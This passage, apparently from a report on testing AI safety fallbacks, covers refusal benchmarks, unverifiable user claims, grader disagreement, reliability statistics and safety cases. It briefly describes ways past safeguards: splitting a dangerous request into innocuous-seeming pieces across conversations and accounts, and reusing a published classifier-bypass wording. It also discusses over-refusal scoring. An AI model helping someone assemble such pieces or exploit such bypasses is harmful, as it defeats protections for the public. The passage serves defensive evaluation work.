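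Tests that count refusals don't suit safe completions well. *PsychoSafe* counts a partial refusal as a refusal, so a limited answer to a harmless question is scored as an error, which is fair if the user needed the rest. But a limited answer to a dangerous question is scored as a success, even if it includes the dangerous information. *Beyond Over-Refusal* reports full answers, partial refusals and full refusals separately on its 580 single-message requests, 340 of them safe. This is more informative, although someone still has to read the partial answers to find out whether they were safe.

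### Claims that nobody can check

Anyone can tell an AI system that they are a nurse. If the claim unlocks a fuller answer, people with bad intentions will learn to make it, and it may then become a sign of higher risk. Suppose 100,000 people ask for restricted information, 10 of them intend harm, and 5 per cent of the others are nurses who say so. If all 10 also claim to be nurses, about 1 in 500 of the people who make the claim intend harm, compared with 1 in 10,000 of everyone who asks.

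Few people gain anything by falsely making a claim that tightens the rules, so a system can take "I'm 13" or "I want to die" at face value and demand proof only for claims that loosen the rules. Some jokes and fiction will then trigger the stricter rules by mistake. By this principle, the accounts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test should have moved to the teen version as soon as the testers gave their age as 13.

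OpenAI's trusted-access programmes place fewer restrictions on vetted biology organisations and verified cybersecurity professionals. Individuals must turn on extra account security to use one of the cybersecurity options, which helps protect against stolen accounts. But verifying a user's identity doesn't establish what they will do with the answers.

Safe completions make users' claims about themselves less important, because an answer that is safe for everyone doesn't depend on who is asking. The claims still matter when someone such as a toxicologist needs the withheld detail and has to prove that need. Even then, proof of identity doesn't show the user's state of mind.

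### When graders disagree

All these scores depend on judgements about which answers are safe, and two careful graders can agree on most answers but disagree about the cases that matter. Suppose two graders read the same 1,000 answers and each marks 100 as unsafe, but 50 of each grader's 100 are answers the other marked as safe. They agree on 90 per cent of all the answers, but on only half of those that each considers unsafe.

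Written rules improve agreement, but they can make graders agree on the wrong thing. OpenAI's automated safety grader applies the company's policy, which also shaped the reward in training. If the policy omits a danger, the model never learns to avoid it and the grader never penalizes answers that contain it. The reviewers who hadn't seen the policy were a useful check, though people without medical training might miss a dangerous error in an answer about painkillers.

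*BLINDSPOT* lets the judge label an action "ambiguous" when there isn't enough evidence to decide whether it is unsafe. Testers should report those cases instead of dropping them. If 20 of 1,000 answers are unsafe and another 50 are ambiguous, the true rate is between 2 and 7 per cent. Experts could then check the 50 ambiguous answers instead of all 1,000.

### Partial answers that add up

The training reward scores one answer at a time, but a user can ask for the pieces of a dangerous procedure separately. If each of ten answers reveals a tenth of the procedure, each may pass as a general overview even though together they give all of it. GPT-5's reply about fireworks shows how this can start. It left out the figures but included a circuit template for the user to fill in with the manufacturer's values. Anyone with the datasheet, professional or not, could then finish the design safely.

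To test for this, experts can divide a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and spread them over one conversation, several conversations and several accounts. They should judge all the answers together, because scoring each one separately would miss the problem. They should also compare the answers with what the same person could have found with a search engine in the same time.

OpenAI uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. If an account shows signs of malicious intent or keeps moving towards something harmful, the company may apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend the account. This monitoring requires the company to store and analyse what people ask over time. It can also wrongly flag a chemistry student who asks related questions throughout a school term.

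Detection is harder when people reach the model through another company's app, because many users may share one customer account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each user's requests, so it can restrict one person without cutting off the rest. A user who spreads the questions over several apps, or over models from different providers, would still look on each one like someone with one or two harmless questions.

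## How to test whether a fallback works

Paired requests can show whether a model picks the right action, but a fallback can also fail before or after that choice. The classifier may miss a dangerous request, the software may fail to switch to the fallback, the fallback behaviour may itself do harm, or normal operation may resume too soon. Each part needs its own test. For example, a company that tests only its classifier won't discover that the crisis number in its chatbot's reply has stopped working.

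### The chance of harm per genuine need

Let *m* be the probability that the trigger misses a genuine need, *s* the probability that the switch then fails, and *f* the probability that the fallback does harm once it is running. If every missed trigger and failed switch leads to harm, the chance of harm per genuine need is

*m* + (1 − *m*)[*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*].

With *m* = 2 per cent, *s* = 0.1 per cent and *f* = 1 per cent, the total is about 3.1 per cent. Perfect detection would reduce it to about 1.1 per cent. Halving the missed triggers would reduce it to about 2.1 per cent, and so would a fallback that never did harm. A team should therefore compare the costs of these two improvements before it spends its whole budget on a better classifier.

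The formula is pessimistic because many missed triggers end without harm, but it omits the exit from fallback. If the system resumes normal operation too early and causes harm in 0.5 per cent of the cases that had gone well until then, the total rises to about 3.6 per cent.

The value of *f* also depends on which cases the trigger catches. A crude trigger passes only the most obvious crises to the fallback. A better one also passes subtler cases, which the fallback may handle less well, so testers should measure *f* again after improving the trigger.

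False triggers are a separate source of harm. Suppose that the fallback is needed once in 10,000 uses and starts needlessly in 0.5 per cent of the others. A million uses then include 100 in which it is needed, about 3 of which end in harm, and about 5,000 false triggers. If the fallback harms someone in 0.1 per cent of those false triggers, it adds about 5 cases of harm, more than the 3 that occur when it is needed.

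Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) measure false trips separately in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook used in the Norwegian oil industry. Their measure is the average number of needless activations in a given time. They point out that a needless shutdown can cause harm even though the plant reaches its safe state, because the plant may have to burn off gas and restarting it brings its own hazards.

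### How many tests a claim needs

A run of tests without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system passes 300 tests with no failures, the result supports the claim that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, because a system that fails 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty. Supporting a claim of below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 tests with no failures.

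Each failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate, to about 4.7/*n* after one failure in *n* tests and 7.8/*n* after three. In ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards missed 3 of 410 attempts, or 0.7 per cent, but the upper bound is about 1.9 per cent. If engineers repair a fault found in testing, they start the count again with new cases, because the repair may have fixed only the examples that failed.

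If the trigger, the switch and the fallback each pass 300 tests, the upper bound on each part's failure rate is 1 per cent. These bounds add up, so the tests support a bound of only about 3 per cent for the whole sequence. Running the whole sequence 300 times without a failure supports a bound of 1 per cent. End-to-end testing therefore needs fewer tests to support an overall claim, while tests of the parts help engineers find the cause of a failure.

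The tests also have to be independent. Auto GCAS completed 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure, which puts an upper limit of 0.18 per cent on the failure rate if each fly-up counts as a separate test. But the fly-ups took place on only 103 flights, and a fault in the aircraft's set-up could have affected every fly-up on a flight. Counting flights instead raises the limit to 2.9 per cent. Similarly, 3,000 prompts written as variations on 100 originals may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests.

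Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, set out further conditions. Testers must draw cases at random from the operational profile, the mix of situations that the system meets in use. The test set-up must reproduce the real environment, and the grader, human or automated, must be correct. If a grader overlooks one failure in five, 300 tests with no recorded failures support an upper bound of 1.25 per cent on the failure rate, rather than 1 per cent.

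### The bands in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It rates functions that act rarely by failures per demand, and functions that act often or continuously by dangerous failures per hour. The demand bands in the table come from Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions*, which mislabels them as hourly rates. The hourly bands come from *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008). The other columns apply the 3/*n* rule to the highest failure rate in each band.

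| Level | Failures per demand | Clean tests needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

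The example with a 3.1 per cent chance of harm falls in SIL 1. An age predictor that misclassifies 12 per cent of minors as adults, as OpenAI's reportedly did at times, would not meet even that level.

Passing 300 tests isn't enough for a product to reach SIL 2, because the standard also covers how engineers design, build and maintain the system. According to Hauge and colleagues, the standard requires a numerical failure rate only for random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, and relies on good practice to address design and software errors. Almost all failures in a safety classifier are design or software errors. A company could therefore quote an excellent failure rate for its servers while the classifier running on them missed one crisis in ten. Hauge and colleagues argue for estimating both kinds of failure, partly because manufacturers often predict failure rates at least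 ten times lower than those seen in the field.

The safety integrity level (SIL) a function needs depends on how often people need the function. For functions that act rarely, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the permitted failure probability as *h*/*d*, where *h* is the tolerable rate of harmful events and *d* is the rate of demands. A fallback can therefore become inadequate just because the service grows. If a fallback is genuinely needed 1,000 times a year and one harmful failure a year is tolerable, it may fail once in 1,000 demands. If the service grows until the fallback is needed a million times a year and the tolerance stays the same, it may fail only once in a million demands, which is ten times stricter than the top of SIL 4.

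Ladkin criticises the standard for treating each hazardous event separately. The standard gives no guidance for a measure that removes one hazard but makes another worse. Fallbacks often do this, as happened when the Cruise car pulled over. A test report that covers only the hazard the fallback was meant to reduce would omit any hazard it created or made worse.

### Failures that wait for a real emergency

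A broken fallback can go unnoticed for months because nobody uses it in normal operation. Hauge and colleagues call such failures dormant, since only a test or a real demand reveals them. If they occur at rate *λ* and engineers test at intervals of *τ*, the fallback is out of action, without anyone knowing, for an average share of the time of about

*λτ*/2.

Suppose the link between a chatbot and its crisis line breaks silently once every two years. With a monthly test, the link is down about 2 per cent of the time, and the chance that it is down rises to about 4 per cent just before each test. A weekly test cuts the average downtime to 0.5 per cent, and a daily test cuts it to less than 0.1 per cent. An automatic daily check takes little effort, so testing only monthly is hard to justify.

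More frequent testing doesn't help with failures that the test can't detect. Hauge and colleagues describe a gas detector that technicians check by feeding test gas through a special port. The detector passes even if dirt has blocked the openings through which gas from a real leak would enter. They also describe a valve that closes in every test but can't close against the high pressure of a real emergency. They estimate such failures separately and add them to the dormant failures.

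A chatbot company runs a check similar to the one with test gas when it sends its chatbot "I want to kill myself" and confirms that the crisis number appears. This tests the link and the display, but not whether the detector recognises the words real people use. If the detector misses 5 per cent of real crises because people express them indirectly, sending the same message every hour won't reduce that figure.

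Hauge and colleagues note that when operators know the fallback is out of service, for example during a repair, plants take temporary precautions or stop production. An AI provider should also decide in advance what its main system may do while the fallback is unavailable. Anthropic's programming interface returns a refusal if the weaker fallback model is overloaded. A refusal is safe for a request about malware but could harm a user in distress.

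### When past tests stop predicting

A failure rate measured on random inputs means little for a trigger under attack, because adversarial users choose their inputs. Suppose that one wording in a million gets past a classifier. A random test of 3,000 wordings has a 99.7 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, but once someone discovers the wording and posts it online, everyone who copies it succeeds every time. It is more useful to report how many hours skilled testers needed to find a bypass, what it unlocked and how quickly the provider closed it.

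Test results from one version of a model are weaker evidence about the next. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, earlier counts of missed triggers no longer gave a bound on the new classifier's miss rate. The problem is worse when the fallback is rarely needed, because fewer cases accumulate before the model is replaced. A service that needs the fallback 200 times a month and replaces its model every three months sees 600 cases per version, enough to support an upper bound of 0.5 per cent on the failure rate if the fallback works in all of them.

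A second safeguard adds less protection when the same cause can defeat both. If two detectors each miss 2 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.04 per cent of cases. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the other, that rate rises to about 0.23 per cent, almost six times as high. Two language models may share such a cause because they learned from similar text. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no feasible test can establish independence at very low failure rates, and that some situations are hard for every system to interpret.

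Testers can still look for shared causes of failure by listing what the main system and its fallback both rely on, such as a power supply, a login service or a team, and disabling each in turn. This would have exposed the weakness in the F-16 in which one electrical failure disabled both the pilot's horizon display and Auto GCAS.

### Matching the method to the part

No single method covers every part of a fallback. The table shows what each method tests best and when a model update requires repeating it.

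| Method | Best suited to | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Rules for switching and exit | Repeat if the rules or their inputs change |
| Labelled data | Missed and false triggers | Always repeat |
| Fault injection | Switching, notice and exit | Repeat a short set; repeat all if connections change |
| Simulation | Fallback behaviour in rare situations | Repeat if the model takes part |
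| Load tests | Capacity of the fallback and its staff | Repeat if speed or the trigger rate changes |
| Live drills | People's response | Keep to a schedule; repeat if their task changes |
| Shadow operation | Effects of a new trigger on real traffic | Run before release |
| Incident monitoring | Every part in real use | Continue, with separate counts for each version |

An update to the main model can damage the trigger even if the classifier hasn't changed. One of Anthropic's checks reads Fable 5's internal activity, which is likely to change whenever the company retrains the model. A team that retested only the components it had edited would miss the damage.

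Switching logic is often small enough for a formal proof that covers every case. Engineers might prove that a trigger signal always starts the fallback within one step, and that the system never leaves the fallback until the exit condition holds. The proof doesn't show that the classifier sent the right signal, and it covers only the logic as written. Ladkin notes that new hazards can appear later in development, for instance when a compiler translates the program incorrectly or someone cuts a cable between two units.

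People first label which cases needed the fallback, preferably without seeing the classifier's verdict. Finding enough genuine cases is difficult. In the earlier crisis detector example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 users were in crisis and the detector flagged 900 of them. Suppose a reviewer who doesn't know about the other 100 reads the messages of 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged users and finds no crisis. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 0.1 per cent of the roughly 994,000 unflagged users, or 994 people, could still be in crisis, so the reviewer can't rule out that the detector misses more than half of all crises. Reviewers learn more from the same effort if they read many cases that scored just below the threshold and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

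In **fault injection**, testers break something on purpose and watch what happens. The EU's valet-parking rules, for example, require the tester to cover a sensor or cut the wireless link. For a language model, testers might make the classifier time out, return an error from the weaker model or remove the fallback setting when the user presses "retry". They should also restore the broken part, because a system may enter its fallback correctly and then never leave it. Faults sometimes coincide, and 20 faults make 190 pairs, so testers usually have to run the pairs automatically or choose those with a plausible common cause.

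Simulated patients let testers repeat a sensor failure thousands of times, but the simulator's mistakes affect every run. For example, if the virtual patients always answer the alarm within five minutes, no number of runs will show what happens when someone sleeps through it.

A load test finds the point at which waiting times start to grow by sending many requests at once, including requests with the same cause, as in San Francisco's robotaxi queue. Testers should then reduce the load and measure how long the queue takes to clear. They should record the longest waits as well as the average, since the average can be ten seconds even when a few people wait half an hour.

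**Live drills.** Drills test the people who have to respond, and they work best unannounced and at inconvenient hours. They are too expensive to run often enough to establish a low failure rate. Thirty successful drills support only the claim that fewer than one in ten would fail. But a single drill can reveal a specific problem, such as a night shift that doesn't have the password for the emergency console. Drills should use a test line where possible, so that they don't occupy a real crisis service.

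In shadow operation, a new trigger runs on real traffic alongside the old one without affecting users. Reviewers can focus on cases where the two give different results. This gives a good estimate of how many extra users the new trigger would affect, but it can't reveal crises that both triggers miss or how people would react to the switch. The provider also has to decide beforehand what to do if the shadow trigger detects an emergency that the live one has missed, because leaving that user without help to keep the comparison clean would be indefensible.

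**Incident monitoring.** Real emergencies test the whole fallback sequence. Hauge and colleagues allow engineers to count a real shutdown as a test only if the records are as complete as those from a planned test. They still require a separate test of any part that didn't operate. Learning only from harm is slow, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a supporting claim is no longer true. In their example, a car should keep one metre from pedestrians, and each breach is a warning even if nobody is hurt. For a chatbot, the indicators might include how long users wait for a human and the share of fallbacks that end in an error message.

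### What IEEE 7009 offers

IEEE 7009-2024 is a standard from the engineering association IEEE on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE (2024) describes it as a practical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, intended for users and regulators as well as developers.

In its original project request, IEEE said the standard would include clear procedures for measuring, testing and certifying a system's ability to fail safely. According to the abstract on StandICT.eu, a European website on technical standards, the measurement would run "on a scale from weak to strong" and come with instructions for improving a poor result. IEEE's summary of the published standard mentions neither certification nor a scale. Wallace, who chairs the group that wrote the standard, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard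 for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, though his note is not an official IEEE position.

A common grading scale would help a city compare two robotaxi companies that describe their fallbacks in different terms, but a grade can't replace a failure rate. A system might be graded "strong" because it has a backup, an alarm and a thorough log, and still fail to start the backup in 5 per cent of the cases that require it. A buyer should ask which requirements a product meets and, separately, what its tests measured.

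The standard is free to download, so a small developer can use it as a checklist. In November 2024, IEEE approved a follow-on project, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, about how to intervene when such a system behaves abnormally. It places these interventions within an organisation's wider safety management, which suits fallbacks that depend on staff.

### What a safety case adds

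Test results don't explain why they should apply to next month's users. A safety case supplies that argument. In the form that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, a main claim rests on smaller claims, and each of those rests on evidence or on further claims. Suppose that a company claims that fewer than 1 per cent of users who express suicidal intent will get a harmful reply. It would have to support at least these claims:

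- The detector recognises such statements in the languages and slang that users write in.
- The restricted mode starts before the next reply and stays on for the required time.
- Replies in that mode are safe, including in long conversations.
- The crisis link works and somebody answers.
- The test cases resemble real use, and the tested versions are the ones now running.

Writing this down exposes gaps, such as the missing launch test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 as a combined system. A good case also includes a description of what would prove it wrong. If the claim about slang depends on data from adults, evidence that teenagers use different expressions should prompt a review of the claim.

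Bloomfield and Rushby include an easily forgotten check that any part of a system its safety requirements didn't call for has no unacceptable effect on safety. For example, a companion chatbot's memory feature could bring romantic role play from an earlier conversation into a crisis conversation, even though the detector and the restricted mode had both passed their own tests.

The company that writes a safety case also chooses the evidence, so reviewers need to see the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

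### How far testing can go

Bloomfield and Rushby belong to a school of dependability engineering which holds that testing alone can't support very high confidence. Their main example is aviation, where a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of getting through another *n* hours is only about 50–50. Reaching even that level of confidence for a billion hours would take a billion hours of testing, which is around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. The stricter 3/*n* rule triples these times.

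Aircraft makers supplement testing by examining the design until they have good reason to believe that it contains few or no faults. Each hour of testing without a failure is then stronger evidence that the system is reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a system is free of faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. A small fleet that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year therefore needs 10,000 hours of testing, and the first year's flying helps to justify the second year's.

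Engineers can't examine neural networks this way, because nobody understands their workings in enough detail. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want to rely on them as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards that engineers can fully check. This is the reasoning behind run-time assurance in aircraft.

Those who rely on statistical and in-service evidence can reply that most fallbacks don't need aviation's failure rates. Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands takes 3,000 successful tests, which many companies can run. Large services also gather experience quickly, and real use includes situations that no designer imagined. Waymo makes this kind of argument when it compares its cars' serious crashes with those of human drivers. Examining a design has limits too, since Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. Bloomfield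 and Rushby themselves cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults in service makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

The two sides disagree less about modest claims than about extreme ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that operational experience and statistical testing can provide much of the support for an argument when the stakes are moderate. But operational experience is useful evidence only if someone notices the failures. A robotaxi crash leaves a damaged car and usually a police report, whereas a user who closes the app after a bad reply and later harms themselves may never appear in the company's data. A million conversations without a reported failure could therefore include many unreported failures.

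The dependability school's remedy is also weakest for conversations, because the guard has to be another AI system, and engineers can again only estimate its error rate from samples. Statistical evidence is then the best available, so companies should claim only what their samples can support, perhaps one failure in 100 or 1,000.

Koopman points out that learning from use also exposes the first users to the greatest uncertainty. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he rejects the approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there was good reason for confidence before the launch. That condition is reasonable for a chatbot or a robotaxi if the initial risk is tolerable and the company can withdraw the system quickly. It rules out learning from failure when a single missed trigger could help someone start an epidemic.
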